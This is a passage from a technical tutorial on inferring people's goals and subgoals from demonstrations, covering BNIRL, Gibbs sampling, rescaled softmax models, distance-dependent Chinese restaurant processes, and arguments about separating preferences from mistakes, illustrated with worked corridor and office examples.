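No stationary policy can give the corridor walk a probability above 1/64. The limit is the same as for the office walk, because the person again leaves three states (2, 3 and 4) once in each direction.

As in the office, recording progress in the state removes the limit. One flag showing whether the person has reached state 5 is enough. With the same error rate as before, a stationary policy that uses the flag gives the walk a probability of 0.43, the same as two subgoals do. But a designer has to choose the flag in advance, whereas BNIRL infers from the walk that state 5 matters.

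The 0.43 for two subgoals is also less impressive than it looks next to 1/64, because it is the probability of the moves given the subgoal each one served, and BNIRL assigns those subgoals only after the moves have happened. It could not have forecast the walk nearly so well, since its prior over groups ignores where and when a move happens. If each move is equally likely to serve state 5 or state 1, the chance of moving right from state 3 is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, both on the way out and on the way back. A stationary policy could make the same forecast, so the limit of 1/64 applies here too, whatever the proportions or subgoals.

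### Finding the groups

Eight moves have 4,140 possible partitions. For a hundred moves, the number of partitions has 116 digits, so a program cannot check them all. BNIRL uses Gibbs sampling instead, which redraws one unknown at a time with all the others held fixed:

1. Compute and store the Q-values for every candidate subgoal.
2. Put all the actions in one group and draw a subgoal for it from the prior.
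3. Redraw the subgoal of each group.
4. Redraw the group of each action.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and report the most probable combination of groups and subgoals found.

In step 3, the probability of a subgoal depends on how well it explains all the actions in its group:

$$P(g_j = g \mid \text{everything else}) \propto P(g) \prod_{i:\, z_i = j} \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

The 2012 paper prints a sum over the group's actions here, but the model implies a product, because the actions are independent once the subgoal is known. Šošić and colleagues use the product in their extension of the method. The difference matters even in the corridor, where the product gives state 5 a probability of 89% for the group of four rightward moves, while the sum would give it only 36%.

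In step 4, the program treats each action as if it were the last customer to enter the restaurant, which exchangeability allows. If n_j now counts the other actions in group j, the update is:

$$P(z_i = j \mid \text{everything else}) \propto \begin{cases} n_j \, \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g_j) & \text{for an existing group } j \\ \eta \, \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g_{\text{new}}) & \text{for a new group} \end{cases}$$

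The program draws the new group's subgoal, g_new, from the prior. Suppose all eight corridor moves are in one group with subgoal 5, η = 1, and the program is redrawing the group of the first step back, from state 5 to state 4. The existing group contains seven other moves, and this step has a probability of 0.1 under its subgoal, so the group's weight is 7 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the program draws state 1 as the new subgoal, a new group's weight is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. The step then starts a new group with probability 0.9/1.6, or 56%. The other leftward moves can then join it, and each one that does increases the group's weight for the rest. With η = 0.01, the same step would start a new group only about 1% of the time.

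### Planning once for each candidate

Earlier methods had to solve a new MDP whenever they adjusted the reward. BNIRL can solve all its MDPs in advance because each subgoal's reward function is fixed. The Q-values for state 5 stay the same whichever moves the program assigns to that state, so steps 3 and 4 only look up stored numbers. The candidates also do not depend on one another, so different processors can solve their MDPs at the same time.

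This works best with a short list of candidates. Michini and How restrict the list to the states the demonstrator visited, so the number of MDPs depends on the length of the recording rather than the size of the environment. A demonstration that passes through 50 squares of a million-square grid requires solving at most 50 MDPs, although each may still be slow to solve.

The restriction assumes that the demonstrator eventually reached every subgoal, though not necessarily by the best route. If the recording stops while someone is still on the way to the kitchen, the kitchen cannot be a subgoal. Šošić and colleagues give the example of two trajectories that head for the same goal and stop before reaching it. Under the restriction, each trajectory needs its own subgoal, although a single one could otherwise explain both. The definition also requires a recorded action in each candidate state,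 so the kitchen counts only if the person does something there, such as staying for a step.

### A test with three subgoals

Michini and How first tested BNIRL on a grid of 20 × 20 squares with a wall. The simulated demonstrator could move in any of eight directions or stay put, and each move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.7. It went to the squares at (10, 12), (2, 17) and (2, 2) in that order, always choosing the optimal action for reaching the next one. Michini and How did not give BNIRL the number of subgoals. Its prior gave the same probability to every square the demonstrator had visited.

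The researchers measured performance by counting the recorded actions that differed from the best action for the inferred subgoals. Averaged over 25 runs, this count reached its minimum after about 40 iterations. After 100 iterations, the most probable subgoals were the three correct squares, but assignments had not settled for some actions that fit more than one subgoal. In the corridor, for example, a step from state 2 to state 3 fits subgoals at 3, 4 and 5 equally well. BNIRL also recovered all four subgoals in the loop task.

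The test shows that the sampler can recover subgoals when the model's assumptions are largely true. The demonstrator's subgoals were single squares, and it reached all of them without choosing a bad action. The count also used the same actions BNIRL was fitted to, so it doesn't show how well the method would predict new behaviour.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Michini and How also prove that the sampler finds the best answer in the long run. Their loss is 0 if every subgoal and assignment is correct and 1 otherwise, so the answer with the lowest expected loss is the most probable combination of subgoals and assignments. (The 2012 paper prints the 0 and the 1 the wrong way round, and Michini corrects this in his thesis.) Every update in steps 3 and 4 gives each option a nonzero probability, so the sampler can get from any combination to any other. As the number of iterations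 grows without limit, it visits each combination in proportion to its posterior probability, so the combination it visits most often is the most probable one.

The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes, and Michini acknowledges that the convergence of Gibbs samplers has been hard to characterise. Redrawing one action at a time can be slow when a whole group needs to change. To merge two large groups that share a subgoal, the sampler has to move the actions across one by one, often through arrangements less probable than either the start or the end. Researchers are still trying to speed up sampling, for example with the data-parallel sampler in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026).

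Even the most probable explanation may have a low posterior probability. For a single corridor walk with η = 1, the most probable combination has two subgoals but only about 2% of the posterior probability. The rest is spread over thousands of alternatives, many of which put just one or two moves in a different group. The best possible expected loss is therefore about 0.98. A user who sees only the most probable combination cannot tell how uncertain it is, so it is worth looking at the other samples too.

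Finally, the theorem assumes that the actions came from the model. If a person's subgoals are not single states, or their mistakes do not follow the softmax formula, the sampler will still converge, but possibly to a wrong account of what the person wanted.

### Subgoals defined by features

A person who wants coffee may be happy with any kitchen. Michini and How allow for this with feature subgoals. A function Φ describes each state by a list of whole numbers, and a feature subgoal is the set of all states with a particular description f:

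$$g(f) = \{\, s : \Phi(s) = f \,\}$$

Every state in the set has reward c, and every other state has reward 0. If the only feature is the type of room, "kitchen" is one subgoal that covers every kitchen in the building, including those the person has never entered. The algorithm and the theorem stay the same, but the candidates are now the descriptions of the visited states.

A feature subgoal requires an exact match on every feature. If the features also include the floor, a kitchen on the second floor and one on the third are different subgoals. The weighted sums in the previous section can instead express a trade-off, such as a preference for quiet rooms that a short enough walk can outweigh. Feature subgoals still depend on a good list of features, and a longer list makes each subgoal narrower.

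### Large and continuous spaces

Even with a short list of candidates, each MDP may be too large to solve. Michini describes two ways round this. The first, real-time dynamic programming, computes values only for the states that seem relevant. It begins with the visited states and those one step away. It then simulates an agent that follows the current values, adds the states the agent encounters and their neighbours, and repeats until no new states appear. On grids with more than 1,000 states, this was roughly ten times as fast as computing values for every state, and the inferred subgoals explained the actions almost as well. On smaller grids, the simulations took more time than they saved.

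The second approach does without Q-values altogether. Michini, Cutler and How (2013), in *Scalable Reward Learning from Demonstration*, presented a version of BNIRL that needs neither an optimal value function nor a division of space into discrete states. In his thesis, Michini compares each action with the one that a simple controller would take if it were heading for the subgoal:

$$P(a \mid s, g) \propto e^{-\beta \lVert a - a_g(s) \rVert^2}$$

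Here a_g(s) is the controller's action, for example a velocity that points straight from s to g. The closer the person's velocity is to a_g(s), the more probable their action. Using a controller avoids the need for a grid of states, which can be very large. Michini estimates that a grid for a flat model of a quadrotor (a small helicopter with four rotors) would need more than 10 billion states to cover one square metre, even at a modest resolution.

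He tried this version on recordings of pedestrians crossing a university atrium in Edinburgh. From 1,000 pairs of positions and velocities, BNIRL found subgoals at the four places where most walkers were heading. It also found a fifth, which Michini attributes to noise in the velocities. In another test, a person carried a switched-off quadrotor around a square. BNIRL placed one subgoal at each corner, and a working quadrotor then flew the same path using the subgoals as waypoints. The sampling took about three seconds.

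However, a controller that heads straight for its target ignores obstacles. If someone walks round a wall, their first steps may point towards the end of the wall, and the program could mistake that spot for a subgoal. The pedestrian results are encouraging partly because people can cross an open atrium in fairly straight lines.

When no suitable controller exists, Michini uses a third method, Gaussian process subgoal reward learning. An agent in a continuous space will almost never land on one exact point, so a reward at a single point is useless. This method spreads the reward over the area around the subgoal. It represents both the rewards and the Q-values with Gaussian processes, which estimate a smooth function from a few known values. The candidates still come from the recording, but the program skips any state that is too close to an existing candidate. The method also needs a model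 of how actions change the state.

Michini tested this method on the radio-controlled car. The state consisted of the car's forward and sideways speeds, turning rate and wheel speed, so a subgoal was a way of moving rather than a place. From the 30-second recording, the program found six subgoals, which Michini labelled as stopping, driving straight, turning left, turning right, drifting left and drifting right. Adding ten more recordings of the same kinds of driving left the number at about six. The car could then perform the manoeuvres by itself, and they closely matched the originals.

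*Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) keeps the CRP but changes the form of the subgoals. It uses the CRP to group the steps of several demonstrations into skills. Each skill has a target region, described by a Gaussian distribution, so the exact subgoal can vary a little from one demonstration to the next.

The number of subgoals the method finds also depends on β. In another car test, Michini recorded right turns of three deliberately different sizes and varied β. Below 10, the method found one subgoal, because it could treat the differences between the turns as poor driving. Between 10 and 60 it found about three, and above 60 it found more, because it treated small wobbles as intentional. Michini suggests using this effect to measure skill. If a driver has been told to repeat one turn, the value of β at which a second subgoal appears shows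 how consistently they drive. But this only works if the observer already knows what the driver was trying to do. The recording alone can't distinguish a careful driver with three subgoals from a careless one with a single subgoal, so the result depends on the assumed β.

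## How an action counts as evidence for a goal

An action is evidence for a goal if it is more probable under that goal than under the alternatives. BNIRL, like most Bayesian IRL, takes these probabilities from the softmax formula, in which the odds between two actions depend only on the gap between their Q-values:

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s, g)}{\pi(b \mid s, g)} = e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a,g) - Q(s,b,g))}$$

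At the office desk, the Q-values for someone heading to the kitchen were 8.1 for going east, 7.3 for staying and 6.6 for going west. For someone heading to the printer room, the values for east and west were reversed.

| Action at the desk | Kitchen, β = 1 | Printer room, β = 1 | Kitchen, β = 3 | Printer room, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 60% | 13% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Stay | 27% | 27% | 8% | 8% |
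| West | 13% | 60% | 0.9% | 91% |

A step east favours the kitchen by 4.7 to 1 if β is 1, and by about 100 to 1 if β is 3. Staying favours neither goal. If β is 0, every action is equally probable, so no action is evidence for any goal. As β grows without limit, a single wrong step comes closer and closer to ruling a goal out.

### Where the softmax model goes wrong

Šošić and colleagues found two faults in this model when it is used to locate subgoals. One is that its predictions depend on the size of the reward. BNIRL gives every subgoal a reward of c, which has been 1 so far. Doubling c doubles all the gaps between Q-values, so at β = 1 the probability of going east to the kitchen rises from 60% to 80%. The person now looks more competent, although the office and the best route haven't changed. A researcher can compensate by halving β, but the model has no standard for a high or low β,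 so a value that suits one environment may be wrong for the next.

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, lets β vary from state to state, since people are better at some things than others. This makes the problem worse when only one person is observed, because the formula depends on β multiplied by the cost of each state. A strong preference pursued carelessly can therefore look the same as a weak one pursued carefully. Lerner proposes to separate β from cost by observing several people who share a goal, but had not run most of the planned experiments.

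The other fault is where the subgoals appear. When Šošić and colleagues applied the model to a short path leading straight up a grid, the posterior probability was concentrated in the corners, along the upper border and near the end of the path. They had expected the likely subgoals to lie in the upper part of the grid, around the line of the path.

This happens because of how often an agent can expect to occupy each subgoal. The agent collects the reward at every step it spends there, so for any state s other than g, the Q-value is a product of three terms:

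$$Q(s,a,g) = c \times \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T} \mid s,a\right] \times N_g$$

T is the number of steps until the agent first reaches g. N_g is the expected discounted number of steps it then spends there, including the first. A larger N_g therefore has the same effect as a larger reward. N_g is high in corners and along borders because the walls stop the agent from drifting away. Subgoals there make the agent look more competent. The middle term shrinks with distance, which makes an agent with a distant subgoal look careless. This favours subgoals close to where the recording ends, even though it may have stopped before the person arrived.

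Suppose a corridor has ten squares, numbered from west to east, and a person has to step east or west every time. They can stay in place only at the two ends, by walking into the wall. Someone whose subgoal is an inner square has to keep stepping off it and back, so with γ = 0.9, N_g is 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … = 5.3. For the end squares it is 10. The person walks from square 3 to square 6. These three steps fit squares 6 to 10 equally well, because they lie on the shortest route to each. The softmax model, with c = 1 and β = 2.2, still prefers some of these squares to others:

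| Subgoal | Probability of the three steps, softmax | With rescaled Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| Square 6 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Square 7 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Square 8 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Square 9 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Square 10 (end wall) | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The second fault comes from the gaps between Q-values, although Šošić and colleagues attribute it to large Q-values. Their extreme example is an environment that carries the agent to the same final state whatever it does. They expect the softmax model to favour that state as a subgoal, but all actions in that environment would have equal Q-values, so none would be evidence for any subgoal. They also object that adding a constant to every state's reward should not affect the inference. It does not affect the softmax model's inference, because the constant raises all Q-values equally.

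### Rescaling the Q-values

Their repair is to rescale the Q-values in each state so that the worst action has a value of 0 and the best has a value of 1:

$$Q^{\bullet}(s,a,g) = \frac{Q(s,a,g) - \min_{a'} Q(s,a',g)}{\max_{a'} Q(s,a',g) - \min_{a'} Q(s,a',g)}$$

The softmax formula then uses these values instead of the original ones. If all actions in a state are equally good, they receive the same value and are equally probable.

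The rescaled values are unaffected by an affine transformation of the reward, which means multiplying it by a positive number x and adding a constant y. Discounted rewards add up over time, so the new Q-values are xQ + y/(1 − γ). The best and worst actions stay the same because x is positive. Both y terms cancel, and so does x:

$$\frac{\left(xQ + \frac{y}{1-\gamma}\right) - \left(x\min Q + \frac{y}{1-\gamma}\right)}{\left(x\max Q + \frac{y}{1-\gamma}\right) - \left(x\min Q + \frac{y}{1-\gamma}\right)} = \frac{Q - \min Q}{\max Q - \min Q}$$

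N_g cancels for the same reason as x. In the corridor, the effect of distance cancels too, so all five squares in the table have the same probability. In the noisy grid, rescaling reduced the false peaks at corners and borders, and the posterior probability extended past the end of the path in the direction of travel. A researcher who thinks nearby subgoals are more likely can still include that assumption in the prior, where Šošić and colleagues think it belongs.

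Rescaling also gives β the same meaning in every environment, because the best action is always e^β times as probable as the worst. If β = log 9, or about 2.2, the best action is nine times as probable. At the office desk, someone heading to the kitchen then has a 70% chance of going east, 22% of staying and 8% of going west.

The drawback is that the worst available action now sets the scale. Suppose the person at the desk could also leave the building for good, which has a Q-value of 0. The rescaled values of going east, staying and going west become 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the probabilities become 39%, 31% and 26%. A step east now favours the kitchen over the printer room by only 1.5 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 before. The same exit would hardly change the ordinary softmax probabilities. Rescaling also discards how much is at stake. If a person has only two routes, the model gives the better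 one the same probability whether it saves a second or an hour.

### People who plan only a few steps ahead

Both versions of the softmax model describe someone who knows the value of every action but sometimes fails to choose the best one. People also make mistakes because they have not thought far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models this second kind of mistake.

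The model randomly draws a limit on how many states the agent can examine while searching for a plan. The search is also partly random, but it favours states where the cost so far plus the estimated distance to the goal is low. When the agent reaches the limit, it follows its partial plan towards a promising state. It searches again when it reaches the end of the plan or finds itself in a state outside the plan.

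The observer uses this model in reverse, to infer goals from actions. It keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every new observation, it extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted what happened. Unlike Bayesian IRL, it does not need to work out the best action for every goal in every state beforehand.

One of the test environments is a maze with locked doors and three coloured gems, in which each key opens one door. In one recording, the agent picks up a key, then has to turn back for another before it can reach the blue gem. In a second recording, it uses its first key on the nearest door and can no longer reach the blue gem. Under Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' planning model, this failure is still evidence that the agent wanted the blue gem, because a short-sighted search for that gem could easily lead to the same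 mistake. BNIRL could explain the detour in the first recording by treating the keys as separate subgoals. The planning model explains it with the gem as the only goal, because collecting the keys is part of the plan to reach it.

Eight people watched ten recordings from this maze, six of them showing poor or failed plans, and judged which gem the agent wanted. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the planning model's and at 0.51 with Bayesian IRL's. In the detour recording, Bayesian IRL still gave the yellow gem a high probability after the agent had turned back, because softmax noise makes it quite likely that an agent will undo its own moves.

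The researchers also tested how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of a trajectory. They ran two versions of Bayesian IRL. The ordinary version sampled states from the whole environment when computing its Q-values. The other concentrated on states in the test trajectories, which a real observer could not know in advance.

| Environment | Planning model | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL, trajectories known |
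|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems (3 goals) | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks (5 goals) | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers (20 goals) | 87% | 5% | 100% |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than chance in the maze and server tests because it could not compute usable Q-values. In the maze, it took an average of 154 seconds per step, compared with 0.86 for the planning model. The version of Bayesian IRL that was given the trajectories ranked the goals more accurately than the planning model in all four environments, though after a quarter of the trajectory the planning model was more accurate in three. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the planning model saves computation than that it describes behaviour better. Some of the test trajectories also came from the planning model, with the same settings that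 the observer assumed. On recordings of five people, the planning model ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases in the maze and 73% in the word-spelling task.

### Learning how people pursue each goal

An observer can also learn people's habits from examples. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) starts with recordings labelled with the agent's goal and trains one policy per goal to imitate the recordings for that goal. To interpret a new trajectory, it measures the average squared difference between the observed actions and the actions each policy would have chosen, then picks the goal whose policy gives the smallest difference.

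For example, a person might always walk to the grocery store through a park to the north, although a route that starts by going east is just as short. If this person leaves home heading east, an observer who assumes only that people take short routes cannot tell whether they are going to the store or to work. GRAIL can learn from the person's earlier walks that work is more likely.

Elhadad and colleagues tested this idea on a small grid with two goals and agents that always took a particular one of several equally short routes. GRAIL identified every goal correctly from the first 20% to 40% of the trajectory. The comparison method, which learns Q-values for each goal by trial and error, did about as well as guessing. In another test, the agents made pointless turns before every action. With six goals and 30% of the trajectory visible, the version of GRAIL that uses behaviour cloning had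 an F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.84, against 0.57 for the comparison method. With two goals and 10% visible, the comparison method scored slightly higher, at 0.83 against 0.80.

When the agents took the shortest routes without quirks, the comparison method did better with two or four goals, and the best version of GRAIL did better with six. So GRAIL helps most when people have consistent habits and the examples show them. All the habits in these tests came from scripts or added noise, and they appeared in both the training and test recordings. GRAIL also cannot recognise a goal it has no examples of.

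### Can simplicity separate wants from mistakes?

All the methods so far get their account of how goals lead to actions from the researcher or from labelled examples. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest combination of reward function and planner cannot replace either source. Their argument assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would not help.

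They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that fit must give the person's policy when combined, and combining them takes only a short instruction. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But at least three absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy:

- The planner follows the policy whatever the reward function is, and the reward is zero everywhere.
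- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the rewards are the negatives of those in the second pair.

Something like the second pair also fits the standard model of noisy behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a reward of log π(a|s), the logarithm of the action's observed probability, fits any behaviour perfectly. Under maximum causal entropy with a weight of 1 on randomness, this reward gives every state a value of 0, so future rewards don't affect the choice of action. The predicted probability of each action is then e^(log π(a|s)) = π(a|s), the observed probability.

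Reversing the signs also works for sensible explanations. Someone who likes the kitchen and chooses well behaves exactly like someone who hates it and reliably does what is worst for them. The second explanation is barely longer than the first, so preferring simpler explanations does not rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann give a more lifelike example of opposite motives. Alice has a poker hand that would lose only to four tens, and she calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think four tens are improbable, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has them. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would probably show which motive she has, but only to an observer who already assumes something about how people act on their wishes.

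Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, but this part of their argument is weaker. A sensible explanation has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, people will pay more for something after thinking about an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. These points show that a sensible explanation contains information that the policy lacks, but not that it takes a longer program. If people plan towards goals, describing those goals and plans might be the shortest way to generate their behaviour, though the problem of reversed signs would remain.

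Other measures of simplicity do not help much. The absurd pairs still do well if running time counts along with program length. Limiting only the planner's complexity permits the second and third pairs, whose planners are trivial, and limiting only the reward's complexity permits the first. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three, but still allows mixtures of them.

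### What assuming goals adds

BNIRL excludes several of these explanations by assumption. It assumes that subgoals always have positive rewards, so a person cannot want nothing or hate the kitchen, and that β is never negative, so nobody reliably chooses the worst action. The recordings do not support these assumptions over the reversed alternative, because someone with a reward of −1 on the kitchen and a habit of choosing the worst action would also go east from the desk 91% of the time at β = 3.

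Subgoals allow a version of the second absurd pair, in which each move's subgoal is the next square. Šošić and colleagues note that a separate subgoal for every state can reproduce any optimal policy. BNIRL's priors usually prevent this by, in effect, favouring simplicity. That preference can work here because the researcher has already fixed the planner.

So assuming goals and subgoals makes the necessary assumption explicit, which lets people debate it, but it does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The choice of assumption can matter in practice. An assistant that inferred that the person in the maze wanted the keys themselves might keep fetching keys after the person had the gem. One that assumed a single goal and limited planning would stop, and might also warn the person before they wasted a key.

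Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, and argue that people must share some of them, since they often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes. Labelled examples can also supply the missing information. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept that behaviour alone is not enough, and train a neural network on behaviour paired with known rewards. The network learns to predict rewards directly, without a model of how people plan. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, its predictions become as accurate as the behaviour allows, as long as people behave the same way in training and in use. But like GRAIL, the method requires examples in which what people wanted is already known.

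## Using place and time to decide where segments begin and end

BNIRL's prior over partitions, the CRP, depends only on the sizes of the groups, so all 35 ways to split eight moves into two groups of four have the same prior probability. Separating the first four moves from the last four is therefore as probable as separating the odd-numbered moves from the even-numbered ones, although a person who changed goals after every move would be very unusual.

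This follows from exchangeability, since reordering the moves turns any of these splits into any other. Blei and Frazier (2009), in *Distance Dependent Chinese Restaurant Processes*, point out that exchangeability is a poor assumption for much data with an order or a location. For example, news articles published close together in time are more likely to belong to the same group than those published far apart. Likewise, actions close together in time are more likely to share a subgoal, because people tend to stay with a subgoal for a while.

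In the corridor walk, the likelihood made up for this weakness, so the groups still came out as consecutive runs. The likelihood no longer makes up for it when people make mistakes.

### Slips and new situations

Suppose the person walks from state 1 to state 5 and back, but on the way out they accidentally step back from 3 to 2 and then carry on. This makes ten moves. As before, a move towards the current subgoal has probability 0.9 and a move away from it has probability 0.1.

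BNIRL has found both subgoals and is redrawing the slip's group assignment. The group for state 5 contains five other moves, so its weight is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The group for state 1 contains four moves, so its weight is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. If we ignore the small chance of a new group, the slip has an 88% chance of joining the group for state 1, the return journey. If it does, the segmentation shows a person who heads for state 5, switches to state 1 for a single step, then heads for state 5 again. Lowering η does not help, because the slip joins a group that already exists.

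As the corridor walk showed, BNIRL's forecasts also don't depend on where or when a move happens. Suppose someone heads for the printer whenever they are in the east wing and for the kitchen whenever they are in the west wing. If the recording contains equal numbers of both kinds of action, BNIRL gives each subgoal a probability of about one half everywhere in the building. Michini and How proposed choosing actions in new states by averaging over the subgoals, but Šošić and colleagues show that the new state has no effect on the subgoal probabilities in that average.

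Michini and others later added a fix called the waypoint method, which puts the inferred subgoals in the order the demonstrator reached them. It runs after BNIRL has chosen the groups, so it cannot move a demonstrator's slip that BNIRL has put in the wrong group. It also needs a measure of distance between states, and it cannot combine trajectories that do not line up in time.

### Linking each action to another

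The distance-dependent CRP builds the assumption about place or time into the prior. In the ordinary CRP each customer picks a table. In Blei and Frazier's version each customer picks another customer to sit with, or sits alone, and people connected by a chain of such choices share a table. If c_i is the customer that customer i picks, and d_ij is the distance between i and j, the rule is:

$$P(c_i = j) \propto \begin{cases} f(d_{ij}) & \text{if } j \neq i \\ \eta & \text{if } j = i \end{cases}$$

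The decay function f makes distant links less likely. According to *Advances in Bayesian random partition models* (2023), f must be finite and non-negative, never rise with distance, and equal zero at an infinite distance. Blei and Frazier consider three shapes. A window allows links only within a fixed distance, a logistic curve softens the window's edge, and an exponential curve falls steadily from the start.

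The ordinary CRP is the special case in which customers can link only to earlier customers and f is 1 at every finite distance. The chance of joining a table is then proportional to the number of people already there.

Now suppose that moves can link only to earlier moves, and f halves with every step back in time, from 1/2 for the previous move to 1/4 for the one before that. If the first four moves form a group, the fourth joins it with a weight of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. If the moves alternate between two groups, the fourth can join its group only by linking to the second, with a weight of 1/4. Over all eight moves, the split into two runs of four consecutive moves has 164 times the prior probability of the alternating split.

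The same decay function changes the preferred explanation of the slip. The table compares two explanations, that the slip was a mistake on the way to state 5 and that it served the subgoal at state 1.

| Odds that the slip was a mistake | Ordinary CRP | With the decay function |
|---|---|---|
| From the prior | 1.25 to 1 | 40 to 1 |
| From the likelihood | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 |
| Combined | 1 to 7.2 | 4.5 to 1 |

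Both explanations have two groups, so η makes no difference to these odds. It does affect the odds of a third explanation, in which the slip has its own group and subgoal. With the decay function and η = 0.1, that explanation is about 6.5 times less probable than the slip being a mistake.

This improvement depends on people staying with their subgoals. If the person stepped back to pick up a dropped pen, the prior would make the correct explanation less probable. A faster decay removes more slips but also more short errands, so the researcher has to decide roughly how long a subgoal lasts. Šošić and colleagues suggest setting the scale of f from the duration of the task or the spread of the distances.

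### Redrawing a link

To find the groups, Šošić and colleagues use Gibbs sampling on the links. The program removes one link, which may split a group in two, and then draws a new one. The new link can point back to its own item, stay within a group, or join two groups A and B:

$$P(c_i = j \mid \text{everything else}) \propto \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } j = i \\ f(d_{ij}) & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are already in one group} \\ f(d_{ij})\,\dfrac{L(A \cup B)}{L(A)\,L(B)} & \text{if the link merges } A \text{ and } B \end{cases}$$

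Here L is the probability of a group's actions, averaged over every subgoal they might have served:

$$L(C) = \sum_g P(g) \prod_{i \in C} \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

The fraction is above 1 when one shared subgoal explains the actions better than two separate ones. In the corridor, with a uniform prior over the five states, L is 0.51 for the first two steps of the outward journey, 0.19 for the next two and 0.15 for all four together. Merging the two halves multiplies the weight of a link by 0.15/(0.51 × 0.19), or about 1.6. Merging the whole outward journey with the return journey multiplies it by 0.003, so a boundary at the turn is very likely to remain.

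A single new link can merge two large groups, whereas BNIRL has to move actions from one group to the other one at a time. In tests on collections of text, Blei and Frazier found that sampling links was faster even for the ordinary CRP.

Because the formula averages over subgoals, the program can group the data without fixing a single location for each group, then compute a distribution over locations afterwards. Šošić and colleagues ran their method on the 2012 grid with three subgoals and a wall. One stretch of the path went round the right-hand end of the wall. Its possible subgoals covered a wide area above the wall, with a sharp edge on the left, because a subgoal beyond that edge would more likely have sent the agent round the other end.

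### Places that share a subgoal, or moments that do

Šošić and colleagues built two models on this prior. Both also use the rescaled Q-values from the previous section.

The spatial model, ddBNIRL-S, links states to states. The distance from one state to another is the expected number of steps by the best route. Two desks on opposite sides of a wall may therefore be far apart, and a one-way door can make the distance from A to B different from the distance from B to A. The program already has the best routes to its candidate subgoals, so calculating the distances takes little extra work. The links cover every state, including those the person never visited. An unvisited state will probably share a group with its neighbours, so the observer can predict what the person would do there.

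The temporal model, ddBNIRL-T, links actions to actions, and the distance is the time between them. It therefore needs a timestamp for every action.

The choice of model matters when a path crosses itself. Suppose someone walks east through a square, loops round and later walks north through the same square. In ddBNIRL-S a state has only one subgoal, so unless both moves suit that subgoal, the model must treat at least one as a mistake. In ddBNIRL-T the two moves can serve different subgoals because they happened at different times. The office walk needs the temporal model for the same reason.

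But the spatial model's restriction helps if the person is following a stationary policy. If someone has gone east from a square nine times and north once, the move north was probably a mistake. ddBNIRL-S can combine the evidence from all ten visits, whereas BNIRL could give the move north a separate subgoal even though the person's intentions never changed.

If a rational person who fully knows an unchanging environment regularly acts differently in the same state, either their reward has changed or the recorded state omits something they consider. A researcher who knows what is missing can either add it to the state and use ddBNIRL-S or include it in the distance and use ddBNIRL-T.

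Prediction with ddBNIRL-T requires a time as well as a place, so the model may choose the wrong segment if a second person runs the same errand more slowly. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) instead infers the current intention with a recurrent network, which replaces the Markov chains of earlier switching models.

A prior that favours short distances can also be too strict. Someone may approach the same kitchen from both ends of a building, or go there in the morning and again in the afternoon. If f falls to almost zero, the model has to treat these as separate groups and learn the kitchen's location twice. Šošić and colleagues allow for this by adding a constant κ between 0 and 1 to a decay function f̄:

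$$f(d) = (1-\kappa)\,\bar f(d) + \kappa$$

Distant items can then still link, and a larger κ makes the prior more like the ordinary CRP.

### A robot arm moved by hand

To test the models on real movements, Šošić and colleagues recorded people guiding a KUKA robot arm by hand. They kept only the horizontal position of the arm, took five readings a second, and reduced each movement to one of eight directions on a grid. The arm's actual motion is more complex, and they chose this crude model partly to see whether the method would tolerate the error.

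One task was a circuit past several markers and back to the start. From four recordings of it, ddBNIRL-S divided a grid of 432 squares into regions that matched the stages of the task. It also predicted a direction for the squares in the middle of the circuit, where the arm had never been. It spread the probability for these squares over many directions, so an observer could see that the predictions were based on little data.

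The researchers compared ddBNIRL-T with BNIRL on eight data sets. Some paths never crossed themselves, some crossed a few times, and the longest traced overlapping shapes such as the petals of a flower. The researchers divided every path into segments by hand and took the end of each segment as its true subgoal. For every moment, they measured the distance between this subgoal and the inferred one. The median error of ddBNIRL-T was usually about one centimetre, the width of a grid square, and on average it was more than 70% lower than BNIRL's.

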